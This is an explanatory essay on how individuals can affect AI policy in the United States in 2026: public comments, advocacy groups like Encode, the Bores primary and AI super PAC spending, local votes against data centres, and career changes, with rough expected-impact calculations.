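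The technology industry complains that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate where the association's head, Matt Schruers, said that differing definitions create uncertainty and that smaller businesses suffer most. He pointed to laws that make websites check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it.

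That conflict is real, but it concerns online safety laws. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets New York's deadline and usually California's 15-day deadline. SB 53 also affects almost no small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied to Schruers that Congress could match the strongest state protections, and that courts can already settle direct conflicts between state and federal law. A national law would still save companies some paperwork, but that is a weak reason to accept lower standards.

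### Public consultations

Few people will ever sponsor a bill, but anyone can answer a public consultation, in which officials invite written comments on a proposal before deciding. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. The experts who advised Newsom had also invited comments on a draft of the report that led to SB 53.

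American federal agencies must usually consult the public before they make a binding rule. They have to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem. A single comment that identifies such a problem can therefore oblige officials to address it, but they can answer 10,000 identical comments in a paragraph. The trade commission's proposal is only a policy statement, which agencies can issue without consulting anyone, so its officials are freer to ignore comments.

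Comments seem to change rules. Susan Yackee's *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006) compared interest groups' comments on 40 federal rules with the final versions, and found that agencies often changed the rules in the direction the comments favoured. But Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) found this effect only for comments from businesses. This may be because businesses send better technical evidence, or because agencies fear that businesses will sue.

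Balla and colleagues (2020) found in *Lost in the Flood?* that the Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass comment campaigns than to technical comments. None of these studies was an experiment, so technical comments may succeed partly because they ask for smaller changes.

Officials also have good reason to distrust large numbers of comments. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one student had generated with software. AI can now write a million differently worded comments, so varied wording no longer shows that many people took part.

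A useful comment identifies a clause, describes a case the clause would handle badly, and suggests better wording. For example, someone in computer security could have pointed out that SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out many cyberattacks that injure no one. Writing such a comment takes a few hours and some knowledge, but no audience or money. But officials have usually settled the main question by the time a consultation opens, so a comment is much more likely to improve a rule than to stop it.

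### When its members stopped having little influence

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025 and now lists ten staff members. Its director of California policy worked in the state legislature for seven years and was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53. Another employee advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Calvin came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode's donors include the Future of Life Institute and the Archewell Foundation. It refuses money from corporations and from executives at the leading AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees.

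None of these people runs an AI company or holds public office, but they are paid to influence laws and know the officials who write them. Encode's leaders had reached that position by 2024 at the latest, when a state senator accepted the group as a co-sponsor. It had taken Revanur about four years. There is little evidence that the hundreds of students who joined during that time changed the AI laws, though they may have helped the group win its first donors and some press attention.

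A rough calculation shows how much a day of professional work might achieve. If the three sponsors together raised the chance that SB 53 became law by 15 percentage points, Encode's equal share is 5 points. If its three employees had worked only on the bill for a year of 250 working days, each person's day of work would have added 67 in a million to that chance, compared with 2 in a million for a day of calls to Congress in the earlier example. The 15 points are a guess, and SB 53 does much less than the law in that example.

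Encode, like Kokotajlo's 2021 post, is an example we know about because it succeeded. Someone who wants to copy Encode's method can start with a bill that already has an author. Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI safety bill failed in Utah after the White House opposed it, plans to bring it back in the coming session. He will need allies and witnesses, and a Utah resident can call his office and offer to help or testify.

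## The 2026 US elections: votes, volunteering and small donations

Several state legislators who wrote AI safety bills ran for higher office in 2026. Doug Fiefia won election to Utah's state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost. His campaign gave people worried about AI an unusual chance to vote for, canvass for or donate to a candidate known mainly for regulating it.

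### The primary in Manhattan

Bores ran in New York's 12th congressional district, where Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years in the House. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on 23 June was almost certain to take the seat. Bores's main rival was Micah Lasher, a fellow state assembly member who had once worked for Nadler. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* describes Bores as focused on reining in AI companies and Lasher on restoring confidence in the Democratic Party.

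Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the race. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stricter safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

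| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe, a public health specialist | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway, a former Republican | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Bores lost by 4,303 votes, or four points, and any of several things besides Leading the Future's $8 million could explain the gap. Lasher had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The same article describes a campaign that focused heavily on Israel, although the leading candidates mostly agreed about it.

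The attacks may even have helped Bores. He polled at around 10% in several February polls, though at 20% in one. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that the backlash against Leading the Future lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. But Public First was also spending millions on him during those months, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the backlash.

### The chance that one vote decides

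Suppose that N people vote for one of two candidates. A forecaster can't know what share a candidate will get, but can draw a curve, f, showing how likely each share is. The area under the curve between two shares is the probability that the result falls between them. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the share by 1/N, so the possible results are 1/N apart. The chance of an exact tie is therefore about the height of the curve at 50%, multiplied by 1/N:

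P(tie) ≈ f(0.5) / N

If everyone else ties, one more vote decides the election. If the forecast for a candidate's vote share is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the curve's height at 50%, f(0.5), is about 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. Dividing that by the number of voters gives the chance that one vote decides the election. With 80,000 voters, it is about 8 / 80,000, or 1 in 10,000.

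The chance drops quickly when one candidate is clearly ahead:

| Leading candidate's expected share | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 55% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 74,000 |
| 65% | 1 in 900,000 |

In a district as safe as this one, the primary effectively decided who went to Congress, so a vote in November had practically no chance of changing the outcome.

In the primary, 79,577 of the 107,890 voters chose Lasher or Bores. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20% in mid-May, with 32% undecided. If we count only those two candidates, Bores had 47.6%. We use a standard deviation of 8 points for that share, because 5 would be too small with so many people undecided. The probability density at an even split, f(0.5), is then about 4.8, and the chance of a tie is 4.8 / 79,577, or about 1 in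 17,000. Three other polls that month had Bores slightly ahead, but using them instead hardly changes the answer.

A tied election could still go either way without the extra vote, so an extra vote for Bores raised his chance of winning by only half as much, about 1 in 33,000. Persuading a Lasher voter to switch had twice the effect, because it also took a vote away from Lasher.

Smaller elections give each voter more influence. In a primary with 8,000 voters, where the forecast is a tie with a standard deviation of 5 points, one vote has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result. State legislative primaries are often about that size, and state legislators wrote the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

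### What canvassers and callers add

A volunteer can influence more than one vote by getting supporters to the polls or by changing people's minds. The evidence is much better for the first. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven to receive visits, phone calls, letters or nothing. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000) reports that visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly and calls didn't raise it at all.

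Later experiments found that calls can work if the caller is an unhurried volunteer. The 2008 edition of Green and Gerber's handbook *Get Out the Vote* estimates that canvassers produce one extra vote for every 14 people they reach, and volunteer callers one for every 38. The extra vote may go to the other candidate, so campaigns first find out who supports them, then remind only those people to vote.

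Changing minds is harder. Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact has no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections, where most voters follow their party. They did find effects in primaries, where every candidate has the same party label. Canvassing for Bores in the June primary therefore had a better chance of persuading people than canvassing for a Democrat in November.

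Someone who worked on the race estimated that a good canvasser gained Bores a third of a vote per hour, and a less skilled one a tenth. The higher figure is believable, since a canvasser who reaches six supporters an hour would produce 0.43 votes at Green and Gerber's rate. At a third of a vote per hour, closing the gap would have taken about 12,900 hours, or 1,600 good canvassers each working one eight-hour day.

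That assumes the last canvasser is as useful as the first. A reader of *Gears for political races* who had helped the Australian Greens was much more pessimistic, saying the party's data suggested that fewer than 100 volunteers were enough to get the full effect of canvassing in inner-city areas. If Manhattan is similar, Bores's campaign may have stopped benefiting from more canvassers long before it had 1,600 volunteers.

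### What a small donation buys

In October 2025, as Bores entered the race, the AI safety researcher Eric Neyman urged people to donate to the campaign in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. Neyman's best guess was that $85,000 given on the first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. A reader of Neyman's later post, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, calculated from this estimate that $3,500, the most one person could give for the primary, would add about 0.04 percentage points.

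| Contribution | Increase in Bores's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| $100 on the first day, by Neyman's estimate | 1 in 85,000 |
| One extra vote | 1 in 33,000 |
| Eight hours by a good canvasser | 1 in 12,500 |
| $3,500 on the first day, by Neyman's estimate | 1 in 2,400 |

The tie formula implies that about 330 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Neyman's estimate then implies a cost of about $255 per extra vote. Green and Gerber's handbook puts the cost of a vote from paid canvassing at around $30 in 2008 prices, so $255 isn't obviously too low for a crowded race in an expensive city.

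But that price can't have lasted, because at $85,000 a point, Public First's $15 million would have added 176 points. Its spending came to about $400 for each vote Bores received, including votes from people who would have supported him anyway. Early donations were worth more, partly because a strong first day shows reporters and other donors that a candidate is serious. By June, the two networks had spent about $23 million, and another $100 of advertising would have made almost no difference. It would take 81,000 gifts of $100 to match what Leading the Future spent.

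Unlike a super PAC's money, a donation to the candidate can still pay for the campaign's own staff and buy advertising at broadcasters' lowest rates, which they have to offer candidates shortly before an election. But political donations are public, and Neyman warned readers to consider the effect on their careers before giving. That matters most to people who hope to work in government.

Even a win for Bores would have changed AI policy only as far as he differed from Lasher. In the earlier example, a day of calls to Congress raised the chance of an AI law by 2 in a million. A day of good canvassing would have matched that only if having Bores in the House instead of Lasher made the law 2.5 percentage points more likely. A $3,500 donation would have matched it only if the difference was about half a point. That is a lot to expect from one of 435 members, especially as Lasher also campaigned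 on AI safety.

### Whether the defeat scared other politicians

Supporters backed Bores to influence other politicians as well as to win the seat. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, by a donor who gave the legal maximum after reading an essay about him, argues that AI companies wanted to make an example of Bores so that other politicians would leave AI alone. The cryptocurrency industry had apparently done the same. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. Porter lost, and Congress later passed laws the industry wanted.

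After the primary, supporters of regulation claimed that the threat had failed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", as quoted by Encode, because his side had shown that it could raise money too. Calvin said that Leading the Future looked much less frightening after the race than before it. He also took its failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat, but a group that voters dislike has good reason to keep quiet even when its spending works. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who want national rules "with strong and smart guardrails".

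Later events partly support Calvin. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit, a business news site. In October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again, and Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

People with a lot of money or a job at OpenAI deserve most of the credit for this. Small donors and volunteers may have helped keep Bores competitive early, before the largest sums arrived. If a humiliating defeat would have frightened other politicians more than a narrow one, each vote for Bores also had some value beyond its tiny chance of deciding the race.

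### Who won in November

In the general election, voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported and 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported. Two of those 48 races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the figures. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law.

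Leading the Future's success rate of 85% looks much better than Public First's 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who have an even chance. It should expect

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 winners

even if its money has no effect at all. Just before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race alone.

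Spending money on candidates who are certain to win can still make sense. The donor may get a meeting later, and blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one. But winners don't always side with their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

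Its largest effort in a competitive general election failed. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's strongest claim to have changed a result may be the March primary in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. NDTV Profit says Foushee won narrowly, in which case the money could have been decisive, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says she "sailed to" victory.

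Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so it is hard to attribute any particular result to AI as an issue. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. In such a year, a group's record depends largely on how many Democrats it supported. Suppose Democrats gain 8 points on average, and one who campaigned against AI companies gains 9. The issue might explain the extra point, but so might a better candidate or a weaker opponent.

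Anger about data centres is another complication. Dozens of places voted to restrict them the same day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats win. Miller and colleagues report that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used it in defeating Republican incumbents. But a voter who is angry about electricity bills or noise may have no view on whether companies should build superintelligence. A new member of Congress elected on this issue could vote to stop a data centre and take no interest in safety testing.

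### Support and salience

Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and in the polling Wiblin cites, 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. These figures measure people's opinions of AI, not how much the issue matters to them when they vote. Someone can think AI is harmful and still vote entirely on the price of food.

A politician mainly needs to know how many votes a position will gain or lose. Suppose 70% of voters support an AI law and 20% oppose it. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over it, backing the law gains 0.7 points. If 5% of the opponents would do the same, backing it loses 1 point. The politician would lose 0.3 points overall by backing a law that most voters support.

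Pollsters can measure salience better by asking people to name the country's most important problem, as Gallup has done for decades, or by asking which issue decided their vote. These answers are still imperfect, because people often name whatever has been in the news.

Public First and Leading the Future existed to influence AI policy, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Their strategists presumably thought other issues would win more votes. Voters persuaded by those advertisements weren't voting about AI, and the winners had no reason to think they were. Other groups did advertise about AI. For example, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June, ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI.

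Politicians, at least, seem to believe that voters care more about AI than they used to. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI much more than they fear the industry's money. Donalds's change of position fits this. Telling a candidate that AI will decide your vote may therefore do more than the vote itself, because the candidate can't learn from a ballot why you cast it.

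### Anthropic's money

Leading the Future's main charge against Bores was that Anthropic, its investors and effective altruists had bought him. Vlasto called him "bought and sold by Anthropic", according to The Verge Today (2026). The charge is serious because a frontier developer could use safety laws to burden its competitors, or to get weak rules passed before strict ones.

Anthropic's funding is less direct than the slogan suggests. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Even so, if Anthropic pays for a group's research and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Leading the Future, though, is in a poor position to complain, since its own money came largely from OpenAI's president and investors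 in AI companies.

Bores had also written the RAISE Act before any of these groups spent money on his race, and its duties apply to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. So the donations can't explain why he supported regulation, though they might have affected what he did in Congress. Someone who wants stricter rules but doesn't trust Anthropic can give $100 directly to a candidate, so that the money at least doesn't pass through a group that relies on a frontier developer.

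The two sides also disagree about what the election changed. Carson called it "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 Democrats, supporters of a law need at least four Republicans, and more to override a veto, so small donors and volunteers may be able to add most in Republican primaries in 2028. Fiefia's win in Utah suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and keep his voters' support.

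## Local votes and objections against data centres

A city council with fewer than ten members often decides whether a company can build a data centre, whereas more than 100,000 people voted in the Manhattan primary. Data centres hold the chips that train and run AI models, and they need land, cooling water and large amounts of electricity. A developer may have to persuade the council to rezone the land, a utility to supply the water, and a power company or state regulator to approve a connection to the grid. Opponents can stop the project by blocking any one of the approvals it needs. If it needs three and each is independently 80% likely, it has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting all of them.

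The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* quotes Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, who says that communities have a good chance of stopping even a $10 billion project because developers spend so much before they get permission. Local opposition can also make a project harder to finance, because American banks now look closely at local support before they lend, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*.

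### From first notice to decision

Early in 2026, residents of New Brunswick, New Jersey, learned of a plan for a 27,000-square-foot data centre on a site where the city had originally planned a park. Less than two weeks later, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to bring back the park plan and stop allowing data centres on the site, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The speed of the decision suggests that the crowd mattered, though the council may have been easier to persuade because the city had once planned a park there.

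A fight in Brighton, Colorado, was over a campus more than 90 times as large, with eight buildings on 155 acres. Stacey Baca, a retired television journalist, noticed that the city was looking for expertise on data-centre noise and asked for its records, which showed that a planning firm had been meeting city officials since January 2025. After hours of public comment, the council backed a one-year moratorium (a temporary ban) instead of the six months it had planned, and members said the turnout had influenced them. City leaders announced at the same meeting that the developer had withdrawn its application.

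*Another One Bites The Dust*, an article in the activist newsletter The Brockovich Report, notes that the companies haven't explained the withdrawal and can apply again. Baca probably had more influence than any one person in the audience, because people can't object to a plan they haven't heard of. But someone else could have done what she did, since a neighbour had spotted the site in the background of a TikTok video.

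### Objections that came too late

Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

In November 2025, city commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, used an emergency vote to approve a $1 billion data centre for Meta without the usual three readings. A year later, voters banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts and removed three commissioners from office. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the city doesn't know whether the ban affects Meta's project, which is already under way.

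Nearby Urbana changed its rules after a developer had submitted a site plan, and the developer sued. It has offered the city $50 million to settle. If the city keeps contesting the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million.

### How much opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a research group, counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. It found 48 in 2025, worth $156 billion, according to Fortune. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives at least 75 for the first quarter of 2026, worth about $130 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the second quarter, which brings the total for the first half of 2026 to at least 120 projects worth about $198 billion.

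Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), the largest recent count, covers only cancellations. It reports that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition, half of it between July and September. Heatmap thinks this total is probably too low, because about 40% of projects have no disclosed cost. But McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the research firm Relae found only 16 cancellations between July and September, worth $64 billion.

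A cancellation that follows a protest may also have another cause. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out that permits or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays in an early Data Center Watch report. Heatmap's total is the fullest available, but nobody knows how many of the projects in it would have gone ahead if residents had not objected.

### The votes of November 2026

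In the 2026 US midterm elections, voters across the country approved 44 local measures restricting data centres. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) found one community that voted the other way, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Anger about data centres may also have helped some Democrats win seats in Congress.

The data centre industry lost votes on 21 ballot measures in Ohio, according to the detailed results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Not all of these measures were restrictions, although news reports often say that 21 restrictions passed.

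| Type of question in Ohio | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres or on large ones | 11 | All passed |
| Other restriction, such as a public vote on each large project | 4 | All passed |
| Reversal of a rezoning decision in Wilmington | 4 | All passed |
| Support for a data-centre agreement or ordinance | 2 | Both failed |

Few of these votes were close. Pataskala's ban passed by 5,418 to 1,941, so the chance that one vote would decide it was practically zero. The people who put the questions on the ballot had much more influence. One resident, Nicole Nawman, started the petition in Urbana. According to Hafeez's *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*, Conserve Ohio, an all-volunteer group, led the statewide effort. The group is now collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban large data centres across Ohio.

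State governments can stop far more data centres at once than a town can. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state completes an audit, as Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports. A month earlier, New York had paused state permits for a year for data centres drawing 50 megawatts or more. Local campaigns may have encouraged both governors, but a town resident had much less influence on these orders than on their own council.

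### Whether fewer data centres make AI safer

Most objectors were not trying to slow AI down. People in Ohio told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and heavy water use, and resented officials' secrecy. Angela Huffman, who helped organise opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI. But if stopping a data centre slows AI, it does so regardless of why people objected.

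The argument that local opposition to data centres reduces AI risk starts from frontier developers' need for computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that companies could once rent the chips for a new model, but now have to build large data centres to keep scaling up. That lengthens the time between planning a model and releasing it. If local opposition lengthens it further, legislators have more time to pass laws and researchers more time to make the models safe.

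The size of the delay depends on how much capacity opponents remove, and estimates of that vary widely. Developers cancelled 25 projects in 2025 that would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough to power a medium-sized city). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares this with the 106 gigawatts that American data centres may need by 2035. The cancelled projects equal about 4% of that total.

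Developers cancelled another 3.5 gigawatts of planned data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). At that pace they would cancel 14 gigawatts in a year. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' demand for power to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, an average of 17.5 a year, so the cancellations would equal 80% of a year's expected growth.

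The 4% figure is too low because it compares one year of cancellations with total demand a decade later. The 80% figure is too high because developers propose more than they build, and many of the cancelled projects would not have opened by 2027. If opponents prevented a tenth of the growth Goldman expects, American capacity in 2027 would be 3.5 gigawatts below the forecast and would reach the forecast level about ten weeks late.

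Some of that delay would have happened anyway. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a forecast that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. A moratorium adds little delay if the project would have spent those months waiting for a transformer.

Frontier developers would probably lose less than ten weeks. They can outbid almost anyone for the data centres that get built, so a shortage would first hurt customers with less money, such as universities and small companies. The bans also don't distinguish between data centres that store videos and those that train the most capable models. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead, so the new bans will have little effect on the models companies train next year.

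### Where the projects go instead

Developers sometimes respond to opposition by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker protections. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a project that moved after pushback in Memphis. But developers also move projects that nobody local has opposed. According to Exponent, Data Center Watch's early report listed several large projects as blocked when local groups had not opposed them and the developer had withdrawn one plan and submitted a similar one nearby.

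Developers may be finding it harder to move a project nearby, because local governments have begun to pass moratoriums before anyone applies to build. After Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Independence County in Arkansas passed a moratorium through 2031 without a specific proposal to consider.

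The evidence that projects are moving abroad is weaker. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as one of the wider consequences of American opposition. But it names no American project that Google gave up for Malaysia and cites no statement by Google about its reasons. Google may have expanded there to serve customers in Asia. Even if Google would otherwise have spent all the money in the United States, it is less than 2% of the $800 billion that Heatmap says the largest American technology companies will spend this year.

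Data centres moving abroad could still become a serious problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but Gulf states are now offering developers energy and capital. American companies could train the same models in places where American voters have less control over them. But residents of other countries object too. People in one district of Seoul had been protesting for 172 days by mid-August, and Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centres.

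Developers can also generate their own electricity, usually with gas, to avoid waiting for a grid connection. They still need permission to use the land, and a gas plant gives neighbours another reason to object. In Upper Sandusky, a company planned a 150-megawatt gas plant to supply a data centre next door. Nearly 77% of voters then chose to ban data centres in the city, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Helen Kou of the research firm BloombergNEF says delays caused by opposition are cancelling out the time developers hoped to save, as Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development* reports.

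### Whether people worried about AI should join in

A reader of the forum post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* thinks people worried about AI should join these campaigns, because the objectors have picked the place where they have the most power. The blogger Andy Masley thinks the backlash is a good opportunity to get more people to think seriously about AI, but he doesn't expect it to make AI safer on its own. He also doesn't want people in AI safety to repeat misleading statistics about data centres.

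People whose real worry is extinction also have a practical reason not to talk about water at a hearing, since a company can fix many local problems with money. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If paying for upgrades satisfies the neighbours, the company can still build the same computers and train the same models.

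A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI safety law, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A town council can refuse permission for a data centre, but it has no power to make a company test its models.

Opponents sometimes stop a project big enough to matter to a frontier developer. A 1-gigawatt data centre planned near Port St. Lucie, Florida, lost a planning-board vote in October 2025, and its developers withdrew in February after the governor proposed AI regulation. Suppose 300 people at a meeting make a council 50 percentage points more likely to reject a project of that size. The figures below are invented, except for the growth rate.

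- Each person's average share is 0.5 × 1,000 / 300, or about 1.7 megawatts.
- At 17.5 gigawatts a year, American demand grows by 2 megawatts an hour, so each share is worth 50 minutes of growth.
- If developers replace 90% of the lost capacity elsewhere, and frontier developers suffer only a tenth of the remaining delay, each share delays them by 30 seconds.
- If a year's delay would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point, 30 seconds is worth about 76 expected lives.

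That estimate for one evening's work is roughly half the estimate for the day of calls to Congress in the earlier example. Without the third step, the estimate would be about 7,600 lives. Nobody has measured how much of the lost capacity developers replace, or how much of the delay reaches frontier developers. The result could be negative if the project moves to a country with weaker rules.

Blocking a data centre the size of New Brunswick's would have a tiny effect on AI, however many people came to object. Someone who wants to slow AI this way should first find out how much power a proposed data centre would use and who would use the centre. Baca's request in Brighton showed that a city's records can reveal a plan more than a year before the council votes.

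## Changing career or paying for someone else's work

People can write to a legislator or object to a data centre in their spare time. Changing career takes months of preparation and may mean a pay cut, but it lets someone spend about 40 hours a week on AI risk instead of one or two. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thinks that people who can change career will have more impact by doing so than by donating. He explained his advice to Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in May 2026, when his new book on careers came out.

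### Three scenarios and two careers

Todd describes three scenarios, which differ in when AI becomes able to do AI research by itself. In the first, staff at the frontier developers are right that this is a couple of years away, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay it until the early 2030s. In the third, today's methods reach their limits fairly soon and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

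He doesn't say how likely he thinks each one is. Some of the forecasters he most respects told him in February that there could be a 10% chance of automated AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

Some people argue that everyone should plan for the shortest scenario, because it is the most dangerous and the world would be least prepared for it. Todd thinks this makes sense for people who are already established. But in that scenario, a student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives. After ten years of working their way up in government, the same person might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much.

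An example with invented figures shows why a new graduate should train first and a senior official should act now. The short scenario has a 30% chance and the second scenario has a 40% chance. Help is worth three times as much in the short scenario because fewer people are working on the problem. The graduate can do 1 unit of good now or 10 after years of training, while the official can do 10 now or 12 later.

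| | Concentrate on the short scenario | Prepare for the second |
|---|---|---|
| New graduate | 0.3 × 3 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Senior official | 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 |

The graduate should train, and the official should act at once. With these figures, the graduate should focus on the short scenario only if it is more than 3.3 times as likely as the second scenario.

The best year to aim for depends on a person's ability multiplied by the value of help. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as ability grows enough to make up for the drop in value. If the value of help falls by 20% in a year and ability grows by 30%, waiting gains 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If ability grows by only 10%, waiting loses 12%. Todd says the best year is the one where rising ability crosses the falling value of help, which isn't quite right because where the two curves cross depends on the units.

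Todd's colleague Rodriguez thinks 2027 could be the last year when most people can make a difference. If she is right, a graduate who spends five years training will be too late. Todd wants people to feel some urgency, but he doesn't think most of them should act as if only the next three years matter.

### Work other than research

When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers effective which staff were hardest to get, many named operations staff, who manage people, hire, keep accounts, find offices and do everything else that keeps an organisation running. Todd says there are also severe shortages in policy and government, and in communications, which includes press work and writing for the public. The field also needs lawyers, economists, historians and engineers who can build defences against pandemics. Security specialists can protect AI models from theft and sabotage.

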